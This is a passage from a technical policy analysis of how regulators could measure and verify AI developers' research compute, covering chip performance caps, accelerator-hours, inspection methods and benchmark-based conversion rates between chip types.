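A budget in operations performed avoids this problem. Running the 70-billion-parameter model takes the same arithmetic per token on an H20 as on an H100, so a developer can't reduce its declared operations by switching between them. But under this budget, reading a token counts the same as writing one, apart from attention, even though writing a token for a single request takes an H100 about 300 times as long. The operation count is therefore a poor guide to how many chips a developer's agents need.

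### Two-part limits in US trade rules

A rule can also limit arithmetic and bandwidth separately. The US government did this in January 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The Bureau had presumed that it would deny licences to export advanced AI chips to China and Macau. Under the revised policy, it reviews an application case by case if the chip has:

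- a TPP below 21,000, and
- a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

DRAM is the memory that holds a model's weights on most accelerators. A chip must pass both the arithmetic test and the memory test, so a maker can't qualify a chip by reducing its arithmetic speed and keeping very fast memory. The exporter must also meet conditions on supply, security and end use.

The Bureau gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The H200 passes easily, with a TPP of 15,840 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. The MI325X passes narrowly, with a TPP of about 20,900 and about 6,000 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's B200 fails both tests. The bandwidth test doesn't change the result for any chip in the earlier table of conversion rates, because the chips with the fastest memory also have the fastest arithmetic. It would mainly affect future chips designed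 like the H20.

The rule also shows that regulators can check both numbers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment and confirm their TPP, DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity. The laboratory can't have a financial interest in the sale beyond its testing fee. A research budget could use the same procedure for chips whose makers also develop AI models, such as Google's TPUs.

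A tariff from the same month uses the two measures more narrowly. President Trump's proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), imposed a 25% duty on certain advanced chips, with exemptions that include chips for US data centers. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* gives the technical criteria. A chip falls under the tariff if both of its figures lie within one of these ranges:

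| TPP | DRAM bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Chip that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000–17,500 | 4,500–5,000 | H200 |
| 20,800–21,100 | 5,800–6,200 | MI325X |

The H100 has the same TPP as the H200 but falls outside the tariff because its memory is slower. The tariff's narrow ranges can pick out a particular product, but they would be useless for a budget because a maker could take the H200 out of its range by slowing the memory by about 7%.

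When US rules limit quantities, they count only arithmetic performance. The January export rule caps a product's shipments to China and Macau at half of its US shipments, measured in aggregate TPP. A later rule restricts the export of advanced chips to data centers that give Chinese companies remote access to a total of more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A research cap set at that figure would allow either 757 H100s or 5,067 H20s, and the H20s would have eight times the total memory bandwidth.

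### A two-part research budget

For a research budget, a regulator would have to add up the bandwidth of the developer's chips, as it does their TPP, and cap each total. Suppose both caps equal the capacity of 100,000 H100s, which have a combined bandwidth of 335,000 TB/s. The table shows how many chips of one type a developer could use, assuming 8 TB/s of bandwidth for each GB300.

| Chip | TPP cap alone | Bandwidth cap alone | Both caps |
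|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| H200 | 100,000 | 69,800 | 69,800 |
| H20 | 668,900 | 83,800 | 83,800 |
| GB300 | 26,400 | 41,900 | 26,400 |

The second cap removes most of the advantage of switching to H20s. It also cuts the allowance of a developer with H200s by 30%, although the extra bandwidth does little for training or for large batches with short contexts. A regulator could avoid this cut by raising the bandwidth cap by half. The limit for H20s would then rise to about 125,600, still far below 668,900. A loose second cap may therefore be a good compromise, since its purpose is to catch unusual chips.

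A chip needs memory capacity as well as bandwidth to handle long contexts. The H200 server in the earlier example held almost twice as many requests as the H100 server because it had more memory. The January export rule requires applicants to declare memory capacity but sets no limit on it.

A limit on DRAM bandwidth would also miss chips that don't use DRAM. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) describes a system built from Groq's accelerator cards, which keep the model in on-chip memory. Each card can read 80 TB/s, about 24 times as much as an H100, but has a DRAM bandwidth of zero. It holds only 230 megabytes, so the 70-gigabyte model would need at least 305 cards. At 16 bits, these have a combined TPP of about 915,000, equal to 58 H100s, so the arithmetic cap would still count a substantial amount of hardware. A regulator could close the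 gap in the bandwidth cap by defining bandwidth as the speed of whichever memory holds the model's weights.

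## Accelerator-hours and how declared work is checked against them

TPP and memory bandwidth describe how fast a chip can work, but a research budget also has to cover how long the chip runs. Accelerator-hours measure only time, so a job that runs on 32 chips for an hour takes 32 accelerator-hours, whatever the chips compute.

Accelerator-hours are attractive as a budget unit because an inspector can count chips and hours without seeing a developer's models or code. But a rule has to define both "accelerator" and "hour", and the choice of definitions can easily halve or double a declared total.

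### What counts as an accelerator and as an hour

Each B200 package contains two dies, so 1,000 B200s running for a day use 24,000 accelerator-hours if counted by package and 48,000 if counted by die. Packages are the more natural unit because companies buy and install them whole.

The hour is harder to define, because a job can hold a chip without using it. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded the activity of 756 Nvidia GPUs on a university cluster every second for 31 days. During jobs that lasted at least two hours, the GPUs were active 61% of the time. They had no program loaded for 24% of the time, for example while a job was downloading a large model, and for the other 15% a program was loaded but did almost nothing.

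A thousand allocated hours on that cluster would therefore count as 760 if a rule included only time with a program loaded, and as 610 if it included only active time. These shares may differ on companies' clusters, since universities run more short and experimental jobs. A legal definition of "active" would also need thresholds like those used by Lei and colleagues, who treated a loaded GPU as idle when its computing and memory activity stayed below 5%, and its data traffic below 1 gigabyte a second, for at least five seconds.

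Many clusters reserve each GPU for one job, so nobody else can use its spare capacity. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) reports that half the jobs on a university cluster of 319 GPUs kept the chips' computing units less than 5% busy on average. If several jobs share a chip, a rule should divide each hour among them so that their shares add up to one. Otherwise a developer could declare four jobs sharing one GPU for an hour as four accelerator-hours. The rule would have to divide the hour by time or memory, since current tools can't measure each job's utilization separately.

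A rule also has to cover jobs that don't finish. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes about three months of language-model development on a Japanese cluster of roughly 800 H100s. Jobs that users cancelled took 73.5% of the accelerator-hours, while failed jobs took 0.3%, mostly because they failed early. Users often set a high limit on training steps and stopped the run when the model was no longer improving, so many of the cancelled jobs had probably served their purpose. A declaration that covered only completed jobs would omit nearly three-quarters of the accelerator-hours.

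Failures waste more accelerator-hours in very large runs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when Meta trained a model on up to 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. If each had stopped the whole cluster for ten minutes (an illustrative figure), the chips would have been idle for 1.1 million accelerator-hours, about 5% of the total.

Allocated time seems the best default for a research budget. It includes failed jobs, cancelled jobs and idle reservations, and the developer can get it from the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips. A developer that doesn't want to use up its budget on idle hours can release the chips. However, an inspector with an electricity meter can see when chips draw power but not who has reserved them, so the developer should also report active hours.

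### Billing records, chip counts and electricity

Cloud companies usually charge by the accelerator-hour because they can't rent a reserved chip to anyone else, even if the customer barely uses it. When an AI developer rents chips, an inspector can compare its declaration with the cloud company's bills. A developer that owns its data centers has no such outside record. Google, for example, is both the cloud company and the developer.

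An inspector can calculate an upper limit on a data center's accelerator-hours by counting its chips. A data center with 10,000 H100s can't supply more than 7.2 million accelerator-hours in a 30-day month. Scher and Thiergart consider it highly feasible to confirm chip counts using each chip's unique identifier, and think inspectors could be ready to do so within a year.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how such an inspection would work. The company sends an inventory with serial numbers and a rack plan in advance, and the inspectors check a random sample of chips against these records. They should also test that the equipment works. In a 2026 smuggling case involving people affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, the defendants allegedly used non-working replicas to stand in for servers they had already shipped to China.

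*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that inspections take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Between visits, cameras could show whether anyone was adding or removing chips, and electricity meters could show whether the chips were running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests putting a meter on each server's power supply.

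A meter for the whole building gives a much rougher figure. *Position* (2026), a paper on the environmental footprint of open-source AI, estimates electricity use from accelerator-hours:

kilowatt-hours = accelerator-hours × average watts per chip × PUE ÷ 1,000

PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data center's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. The rest goes mostly to cooling. Chips typically draw 60% to 80% of their rated power, which for a 700-watt H100 is 420 to 560 watts. Suppose the data center with 10,000 H100s uses 4 million kilowatt-hours in the month and has a PUE of 1.2. The formula then gives between 6.0 and 7.9 million accelerator-hours, but 10,000 chips can't run for more than 7.2 million hours in a 30-day month. This estimate would be enough to detect that a declaration of 3 million was too low, but it couldn't confirm a research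 share of 5%.

Even a meter on each server can't reliably separate active chips from idle ones. In one job that Lei and colleagues recorded, an Nvidia L40S drew about 110 watts while its program did nothing, compared with 35 watts after the program ended.

### Hours on old and new chips

The main weakness of accelerator-hours is that a new chip does far more in an hour than an old one. The table shows how many hours each of four Nvidia chips would need to perform 10²⁴ operations at 16 bits, running at 50% of its peak rate.

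| Chip | Peak 16-bit rate (TFLOP/s) | Accelerator-hours for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | 4.4 million |
| A100 | 312 | 1.8 million |
| H100 | 990 | 561,000 |
| GB300 | 2,500 | 222,000 |

Under a cap of 561,000 accelerator-hours, a developer with GB300s could perform 2.5 times as many operations as one with H100s. The gap is wider on Epoch AI's inference index. A declaration should therefore list the hours for each type of chip separately. A regulator can then multiply the hours for each type by its conversion rate, and correct the total later if a rate is wrong.

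### Converting declared operations into hours

Counting hours shows how much chip time a developer used, but not whether its declared work would need that much. If the declared work explains nearly all the chip time, the developer can't have run much else on those chips. Baker and colleagues call the comparison of declared work with chip time "compute accounting". They describe three ways to do it, all of which assume that the inspector has already found the developer's data centers.

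The simplest method assumes that the developer ran its declared work efficiently:

accelerator-hours accounted for = declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × assumed utilization)

The inspector calculates the fewest accelerator-hours that the declared work could plausibly have taken and compares them with the accelerator-hours that the chips were active. The calculation divides a verified count of the declared operations by the chip's peak rate times the best utilization that the developer could plausibly have reached. An inspector who doesn't trust the chipmaker's specifications could measure the chip against a reference chip.

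Suppose a developer declares 10²⁴ FLOP on H100s, and the inspector assumes 50% utilization. At its 16-bit peak, an H100 performs 3.564 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour:

10²⁴ ÷ (3.564 × 10¹⁸ × 0.5) ≈ 561,000 hours

If the developer really achieved 40%, the same work took longer:

10²⁴ ÷ (3.564 × 10¹⁸ × 0.4) ≈ 701,000 hours

The meters recorded 701,000 accelerator-hours, and the declared work accounts for 561,000 of them. The developer used the other 140,000 honestly but can't account for them. The inspector can't ignore these hours, because they equal 16 H100s running for a year, enough for another 2.5 × 10²³ operations at the assumed 50% utilization.

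The opposite error occurs when the developer is more efficient than the inspector assumes. At 60% utilization, 10²⁴ operations take about 468,000 hours, but the inspector still accepts 561,000. The developer could spend the remaining 93,000 hours on undeclared work, and the totals would still match. Those hours would provide about 2 × 10²³ operations, a fifth of the declared amount.

Baker and colleagues would have inspectors assume a high utilization, because missing a violation is worse than questioning an honest developer. But an honest developer then has more hours to explain. The unexplained share of hours is 1 − (real utilization / assumed utilization). *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites utilization of 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 on H100s. If an inspector assumed 43% for a run at 38%, 12% of its hours would be unexplained.

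Most work is less carefully tuned than that. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* reviewed Nvidia's own clusters and found that training averaged about 20% of peak throughput over two weeks, below the healthy range of 35% to 50%. At 20%, the 10²⁴ operations would take 1.4 million hours, and a checker who assumed 50% would be unable to account for 60% of those hours.

The error could be larger for research inference, such as the 30,000 agents in the earlier example. If the inspector assumed 10% utilization and the developer achieved 1%, nine-tenths of the developer's hours would look suspicious. The inspector would therefore need a separate utilization figure for each combination of model, chip, batch size and context length, rather than a single figure for all inference.

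The assumed utilization also has to specify the number format. In an unofficial benchmark run, the SAKURAONE cluster achieved 757 TFLOP/s on each H100. *SAKURAONE* reports this as 38% utilization, based on the chip's 8-bit peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s, but it would be 76% of the 16-bit peak. An inspector who assumed 50% of the 16-bit peak would accept about one and a half times as many hours as the run needed.

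Errors in the declared operations, even unintentional ones, make the calculated hours wrong by the same proportion. Nvidia found one training job whose software reported 54% utilization when the chip's counters showed 26%, because the software used the wrong formula for the model's design. Hours calculated from the software's operation count would be about twice what the job actually took.

Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce these errors. Inspectors could use the utilization other developers have achieved on similar work, or model the best speed a particular cluster could reach. They could also help an inefficient developer improve, perhaps with compensation, although a government might object to giving a rival technical help.

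Avellar and Grunewald use the same relationship in reverse to estimate how many FLOP cloud companies supply to each customer. If nobody has measured the utilization, the cloud company can apply a default to the hours it billed. It then checks that the hours for all jobs add up to the total on its bills. With a default of 50%, the developer that used 701,000 hours would appear to have performed 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter more than it did. A default would make developers whose utilization is below it reach a FLOP cap too early, and would let those above it exceed the cap.

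### Estimating operations from measurements

An inspector can avoid assuming a utilization by estimating the operations from physical measurements, usually of electric power:

hardware FLOP = energy used × operations per joule

Hardware FLOP, unlike model FLOP, include repeated work. Because operations per joule can change from moment to moment, the inspector has to do this calculation for short intervals and add up the results. The amount that the declared work explains is:

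hardware FLOP accounted for = declared model FLOP × allowed ratio of hardware FLOP to model FLOP

The strictest ratio is 1, which leaves no allowance for repeated work. That suits most inference, but it would make training less efficient by ruling out recomputation.

Suppose each H100 draws 700 watts. Over 561,000 H100-hours, the chips use about 393,000 kilowatt-hours, or 1.41 × 10¹² joules. At 50% utilization, an H100 performs about 7.1 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, which gives the expected 10²⁴ operations. But if the chips could do 25% more operations per joule than the inspector believed, the same meter reading would be consistent with 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations.

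The right number of operations per joule is hard to determine. Baker and colleagues explain that it depends on the number format, the clock speed, the cooling and how often the chip moves data to and from memory. An inspector might only be able to say that a reading fits either one amount of training or a different amount of inference. The developer would then have to produce results that match one of the two.

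*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings from Nvidia A100s could, in the worst case, leave room for undeclared computation equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared format. Re-executing the declared work, along with other restrictions, narrowed this to 0.059 times capacity in the most favourable case. That is still slightly more than the 5% of compute left for research in the AI Futures Project's example, so a power meter alone can't enforce a cap of that size.

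Counters inside the chip are more precise. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* estimates utilization from two of them:

utilization = share of cycles in which the matrix circuits are active × clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed

If the matrix circuits were active in 45% of cycles and the clock ran at 89% of its maximum, utilization would be 40%. Such a reading would explain the 140,000 leftover hours in the earlier example. In controlled tests, the estimate came within two percentage points of the utilization calculated from the work itself, after a correction for padding. (Chips process tables of numbers in fixed blocks and fill incomplete blocks with zeros, which adds 2% to 3% to the operations on average for large, well-aligned tables.)

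The counters don't record the number format, so the inspector also needs to know which format the developer used. Nvidia designed the method for companies that want to find waste in their own clusters, so an inspector would need assurance that nobody had altered the readings.

### Matching the pattern of declared work

The last method in Baker and colleagues doesn't require an estimate of operations at all. Running a particular model produces a characteristic pattern of power use and data traffic over time, known as its physical signature. The inspector counts an hour as explained if the chip's pattern matches the signature of work that the developer has declared and the inspector has verified:

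accelerator-hours accounted for = accelerator-hours with an expected signature

The inspector first has to learn the signatures. One way is to run the declared work on similar chips in a secure facility. Scher and Thiergart describe another way, in which an inspector gets temporary access to the developer's code and records the signature while confirming what the chips are running. After that, the inspector needs only the measurements.

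Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 by recording the electric current it drew for 23.4 hours. He fitted a statistical model to the current during permitted work, which was inference and idle time. The model then flagged at least 99.9% of the short recordings that contained prohibited training, including training the operator had tried to disguise. It usually raised an alarm within a few seconds and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

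This is promising for one chip, but a data center has many more. If 100,000 chips each produced false alarms at the same rate, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour, so they would have to combine readings from many chips before investigating. The method also depends on good recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor raised alarms during almost all of it. Other faults in the recordings can make the monitor miss training without any sign of trouble, so an inspector would need to supervise the recording closely.

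Checking a research budget would also require a harder distinction than the one tested. Training and inference produce different patterns, but an agent that writes code for the developer's own researchers may run on the same model and chips as one that writes code for a customer, and there is little reason to expect their current to differ. A signature could confirm that a chip is running inference, but not whether it is serving researchers or customers.

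### Verifying the declared work itself

All three methods depend on the inspector knowing that the declared work took place. Comparing 10²⁴ declared operations with the chip time proves little if the developer made up the declaration.

The main proposal is to rerun random samples of the work. For inference, the inspector takes some of the logged requests, runs them on the same model and checks that the outputs match. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the developer must record the starting values of its random-number generators to make an exact match possible. Rounding can also differ if the chip adds numbers in a different order, and some mixture-of-experts models send a request to different experts depending on what else is in the batch. Baker and colleagues consider these problems solvable, and estimate that storing the requests and outputs would add only about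 0.01% to the cost of inference. The inspector also has to look for duplicates, because a job logged twice would account for twice the hours it used.

Access is the larger obstacle. To run the samples, an inspector needs the model, the code and the requests, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets and may include customers' private data. Scher and Thiergart propose running the samples in a data center that both sides trust and that reports only whether the work matched the declaration. They think building one would be very hard for rival governments. It is probably easier for a national regulator and a company, because the company already has to trust the regulator with other confidential information.

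Some of the records could stay with the developer until an inspector asked for them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the inspector record a hash of all the data entering and leaving a data center. A hash is a short code calculated from the data, and any change to the data would almost certainly change the code. The inspector can't read the traffic from the hashes but can use them later to check whether the developer has altered its logs.

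### Which declarations an inspector can confirm

Direct inspection works well for hardware and time, and much less well for the purpose of the work.

| Declared quantity | What the inspector can confirm on site | What else the inspector needs |
|---|---|---|
| Total TPP, H100-equivalents or memory bandwidth | Number and type of chips | Published specifications or laboratory tests |
| Total accelerator-hours | Number of chips and the time they draw power | Scheduler logs, if the rule counts allocated time |
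| Hardware FLOP | An upper limit from peak rates, and a rough estimate from power | Number formats and trusted chip counters, or re-execution |
| Model FLOP | The same upper limit | Model details, token logs and re-execution of samples |
| Research share, in any unit | Very little, if research and customer work share servers | Job labels, request logs and sometimes code |

The last row matters most for a cap on research. A developer could make its research share easier to verify by running all its research on separate servers. An inspector could then count those accelerator-hours directly, and would need the logs mainly to check that no research was running on the servers that handle customer requests. The developer would lose some flexibility, since it couldn't use those customer servers for research when they sat idle at night, but it would have to reveal much less about its models and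 code.

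## Keeping conversion rates valid as hardware changes

An inspector can confirm how many hours each type of chip ran, but adding up hours on different chips requires a conversion rate for each type. Somebody has to set that rate whenever a new chip comes out and correct it if it is wrong. The rate can be based on the maker's specifications, tests on sample work, or what customers pay.

| Source of the rate | Who sets it | What it captures | How it can go wrong |
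|---|---|---|---|
| Rated specifications | The chip maker, under a formula the regulator chooses | Peak arithmetic, and memory speed if the formula includes it | Makers design chips around the formula |
| Measured performance | Whoever chooses the test work and runs it | Arithmetic, memory, communication and software together | Poor tuning, or test work that no longer resembles real work |
| Price | Buyers and sellers | Whatever buyers value, including software | Shortages, subsidies, tariffs and private contracts |

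### How export-control scores aged

Export control has relied on rated specifications for decades. From August 1991 to April 2006, the US government scored computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains that the government dropped CTP because processors had become far more complex and it no longer ranked computers correctly. It greatly overstated the performance of machines built from ordinary processors relative to vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers. CTP was also hard to calculate. Exporters sometimes needed a maker's confidential design details, and even then experts disagreed about the right value.

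In 2005 the United States and Japan proposed a replacement called adjusted peak performance (APP). The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control group, accepted it unanimously. The formula is:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is each processor's peak rate, in trillions of operations a second, on numbers of at least 64 bits. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT). Two of the guide's examples are an AMD Opteron core, which performs two operations per cycle at 2.6 gigahertz, and a processor from Cray's X1E vector supercomputer, which performs 16 per cycle at 1.13 gigahertz:

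Opteron: 0.0052 × 0.3 = 0.00156 WT

X1E: 0.018 × 0.9 ≈ 0.0163 WT

The vector processor's peak rate is about 3.5 times the Opteron's, but its score is more than ten times as high. The weight of 0.9 reflects the share of peak that vector machines had reached on important applications. APP therefore uses a rough measurement to adjust the rated speed, without requiring exporters to run a benchmark. A research budget could similarly give one weight to chips with unusually fast memory and another to the rest. Two or three classes would be easier to agree on than a separate test result for every chip, although a maker could design a chip to fall just inside the class with the lower weight.

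The U.S. Department of Commerce wanted a single-number rating that was easy to complete, independent of software and open to government audit. The guide also covers computers that the maker can speed up later for a fee. The exporter rates such a computer as shipped and recalculates the rating if the maker unlocks more speed. A budget would need a similar rule for firmware updates that change a chip's peak rate.

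Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) is a poor fit for AI chips because it counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. A chip with only 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic scores zero, however fast it runs AI models. The US government later added Total Processing Performance (TPP) for AI chips, which counts the shorter formats. TPP doesn't measure memory bandwidth, so the January 2026 export rule for China and Macau limits that separately. Regulators who adopt a formula for research budgets should expect to revise it too.

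### The physics grid's benchmark

Particle physicists have a closer precedent for a research budget, because they add up computing time across many types of processor every month. The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid, which processes data from the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, combines around 1.3 million processor cores in 164 data centers, according to *Optimisation of ATLAS computing resource usage through a modern HEP Benchmark Suite* (2025).

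Each participating country contributes a share of the computing. As Giordano, Barbet and colleagues (2023), in *HEPScore*, explain, the grid decided against comparing contributions by cost because countries buy and run their computers in different ways. It uses this formula instead:

computing delivered = seconds of processor time × benchmark score

A site with several types of server reports their average score, weighted by the number of each type. Like the European Commission's average of peak rates, this average is accurate only if fast and slow servers are equally busy.

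From 2009 the benchmark was HEP-SPEC06, a selection of general-purpose programs from an industry-standard suite. It gradually stopped resembling the physicists' own software. *Using HEP experiment workflows for the benchmarking and accounting of WLCG computing* (2020) reports that physics programs completed fewer instructions per clock cycle than the benchmark did. The share of processor time spent on activities such as doing useful work or waiting for data could differ by 20% or more. The industry suite was retired in 2018, and its successor had the same problems and would have required every site to buy a new licence.

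The physicists therefore built HEPScore23 from their own programs. Its seven workloads, taken from five experiments, simulate particle collisions or reconstruct them from detector signals. Each workload comes in a container, a package that holds the program and its input data, so every site runs the same version. The test runs each workload three times and takes about 3.5 hours on the reference server. Repeated results agree to within 1%. All seven workloads count equally, because other weightings made little difference.

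The physicists scaled the new unit, HEPScore23, to equal the old one, HEP-SPEC06, on the reference server, which uses Intel's Xeon Gold 6326 processor. *Deployment HEPscore from the accounting perspective* (Andreeva and Coveney, 2022) points out that this kept changes to the accounting system small. The physicists planned the switch for April 1, 2023, when the new yearly pledges began. Sites could keep the old scores for existing servers without re-testing them, and would use the new benchmark for new purchases.

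The two benchmarks agree exactly only on the reference server. Giordano and colleagues found that HEPScore23 gives older servers lower scores than HEP-SPEC06 did, and that the ratio of the new score to the old rises for newer servers. A site that kept the old scores for its old servers therefore got somewhat more credit than it would have under HEPScore23. In a presentation about the change, Dewhurst (2023) proposed re-testing a few machines from each older generation over time and updating the accounts if the difference was significant.

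If a regulator copied this approach, developers under an absolute cap would want low scores for their chips, whereas grid sites want high scores because they have pledged to supply computing. Developers who could choose which chips to re-test would pick those whose scores were likely to fall, so a regulator should re-test either a whole generation of chips or none of it.

ATLAS, one of the collider's experiments, also checks the scores that grid sites publish by running the benchmark on their working servers. A regulator could do the same on a random sample of a developer's servers. But it couldn't reuse HEPScore23 itself, which had no GPU test as of May 2024, according to *Benchmarking with HEPScore23* (Elmsheuser, 2024).

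### Exchange rates at US research centers

US research computing centers convert computing time between machines to charge researchers consistently. XSEDE, a network of sixteen research systems, based its conversion rates on Linpack, a program that solves a large set of linear equations. *Performance Comparison of Scientific Applications on Cray Architectures* (You, Budiardja and colleagues) compares rates of this kind with the speed of six scientific programs on three Cray supercomputers.

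By Linpack, a core-hour on Darter, the newest machine, was worth 2.06 core-hours on Kraken, the oldest. Five of the six programs gained more than that. A plasma simulation used about a tenth as many core-hours on Darter as on Kraken, which You and colleagues attribute to Darter's faster network. The sixth program, NAMD, which simulates molecules, gained less than 2.06. NAMD was also the most used program on XSEDE machines such as Kraken, so the official rate overstated Darter's value for some of XSEDE's most common work.

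The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) charges ten times as much for an hour on a GPU node of its Kestrel supercomputer as for an hour on a CPU node. The GPU node's peak speed is about 29.5 times as high (245 TFLOP/s against 8.3 TFLOP/s). Setting the charge ratio below the speed ratio makes sense if programs reach a smaller share of peak speed on GPUs than on CPUs, and it also encourages researchers to use GPUs.

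Charges at these centers can reflect priorities as well as performance. The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) multiplies a job's hours by the number of nodes, a factor for the machine, and a factor for the type of service. NERSC's *QOSes and Charges* gives the example of a four-hour job on three nodes that is charged six hours instead of twelve because it runs in a queue with a service factor of 0.5. A research budget should leave out such discounts, since the chips do the same work either way.

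### Rates based on price

ACCESS, XSEDE's successor, comes closer to a price system. Researchers receive credits and exchange them for time on particular machines. A credit is worth about one core-hour or one gigabyte of storage, according to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*, and an hour on a GPU takes more credits. Each computing center sets the rate for its own machines.

Under a pilot scheme described in ACCESS's *Variable Marketplace RP Documentation*, centers can adjust these rates in response to demand. They can also offer a temporary discount to attract users to a machine that is underused. This is a sensible way to fill idle computers, but under a research cap it would let a developer lower its declared total by discounting its own chips. A regulator would need to use prices that the developer doesn't control, such as the rent for an hour on each chip:

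conversion rate = rent for one chip-hour ÷ rent for one H100-hour

If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and a GB300 for $6 (illustrative prices), the GB300 counts as three H100s. This rate reflects memory and software, because customers will pay more for a chip that serves more requests. IFP found that Blackwell chips and the H200 were nearly equal on many inference workloads after adjusting for price, which suggests that prices track inference performance fairly well.

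Prices also change for reasons unrelated to performance. If a shortage raised the GB300's rent to $9, a developer with 20,000 of them would go from 60,000 to 90,000 H100-equivalents without buying a chip. Tariffs, subsidies and export controls could give the same chip a different conversion rate in each country, which would be a serious problem for a treaty. Google sets the rent for its TPUs and also uses them to develop its own models, so it could influence its own conversion rate. Averaging prices over a year or more would smooth out price spikes from shortages but not remove the other distortions.

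Prices would work better as a check on rates that were set another way. If buyers consistently paid far more for a chip than its official rate implied, the regulator would have a reason to retest the chip.

### What a benchmark for research inference would specify

A benchmark would account for memory limits better than TPP does, but its designers would have to make several choices that affect the result. AI companies are unlikely to hand over their best models for testing, so the benchmark should use open-weight models, which anyone can download. It should include at least one mixture-of-experts model and one conventional model, because the two types use memory differently.

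Context length affects the conversion rate most. In the earlier calculations for a 70-billion-parameter model, an H20 is worth 0.28 H100s for batches of 32 short requests, but 1.17 for long contexts and long outputs. The table combines the two rates as a weighted geometric mean, which gives consistent results whichever chip is the reference.

| Weight on long-context work | H20's value in H100s | H20s allowed under a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents |
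|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.37 | 272,000 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 176,000 |
| 80% | 0.88 | 114,000 |

A cap in TPP would allow about 669,000. All three benchmark rates are much closer than the TPP rate to the chip's real usefulness for text generation. But the choice of weights changes the allowance by more than a factor of two, whereas the physicists found that weighting hardly mattered. A regulator should take the weights from logs of how research agents use their models, and update the weights as usage changes.

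The test also needs a minimum speed for each agent. Without one, a chip could get a high score by running so many agents at once that each is too slow to be useful. But a minimum can produce odd results. In the earlier single-request example, a minimum of 50 tokens a second would admit an H20 but disqualify an H100. The test should let developers split the model across several chips, as they do in practice, and divide the score by the number of chips. It should also fix the power limit, which changed the ranking of the H100 and H200 in the earlier benchmark.

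The test could require a level of accuracy and leave the number format open. If every chip had to run at 8 bits, the GB300's score would not reflect its fast 4-bit arithmetic. It might be better to require that the model keep at least 99% of its 16-bit score on a set of tasks. Nemotron 3.5 Super's median result met that standard at 4 bits.

Software can change a score as much as a new chip does. The U.S. Department of Commerce notes that compilers and tuning can in some cases double an application's performance on the same machine. Suppose a regulator tests a GB300 soon after its release and rates it at four H100s. If better software then doubles the GB300's speed but not the H100's, the correct rate becomes eight, and a cap that still uses the old rate allows twice as much work on GB300s as intended. If the software doubles the speed of both chips, the correct rate is still four.

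Fixing the software in a container, as the physicists do, makes results easy to reproduce, but the results slowly go out of date. Testing every chip once a year with the best software available on a set date seems a reasonable compromise. The regulator would also have to guard against deliberately poor tuning, since a developer under an absolute cap benefits from a low score. It could use an independent laboratory, as the January 2026 export rule does, and accept the highest result anyone had demonstrated.

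NERSC warns that a fixed set of benchmarks eventually stops being a good guide because makers adapt their systems to any test that becomes popular, and it gives Linpack as an example. Makers usually do this to raise their scores, but under a research cap they could sell more chips by designing them to score poorly but work well. The physicists wanted their workloads to stay stable for two or three years, and that would also be a sensible interval for replacing the models in an AI benchmark.

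### A fixed reference chip or periodic rebasing

The H100 will eventually become an awkward reference because makers will stop producing it and new models may not run well on it. A regulator could then rebase the unit by replacing the reference chip and converting every rate and limit to match, so that no developer gains or loses. For example, if a GB300 counted as 2.5 H100s and became the new reference, an H100 would count as 0.4 GB300s, and a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents would become 40,000 GB300-equivalents.

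In practice, rounding and haste can change the totals. NERSC replaced the IBM POWER3 hour with the Cray XT4 hour for 2009, and Verdier (2008), in *more on usage units on the 2009 ERCAP request form*, gives the old and new rates:

| Machine | Old rate, in POWER3 hours | Old rate ÷ 6.5 | New rate, in XT4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin (Cray XT4) | 6.5 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Bassi | 6.0 | 0.92 | 1.0 |
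| Jacquard | 3.6 | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| DaVinci | 4.0 | 0.62 | 0.6 |

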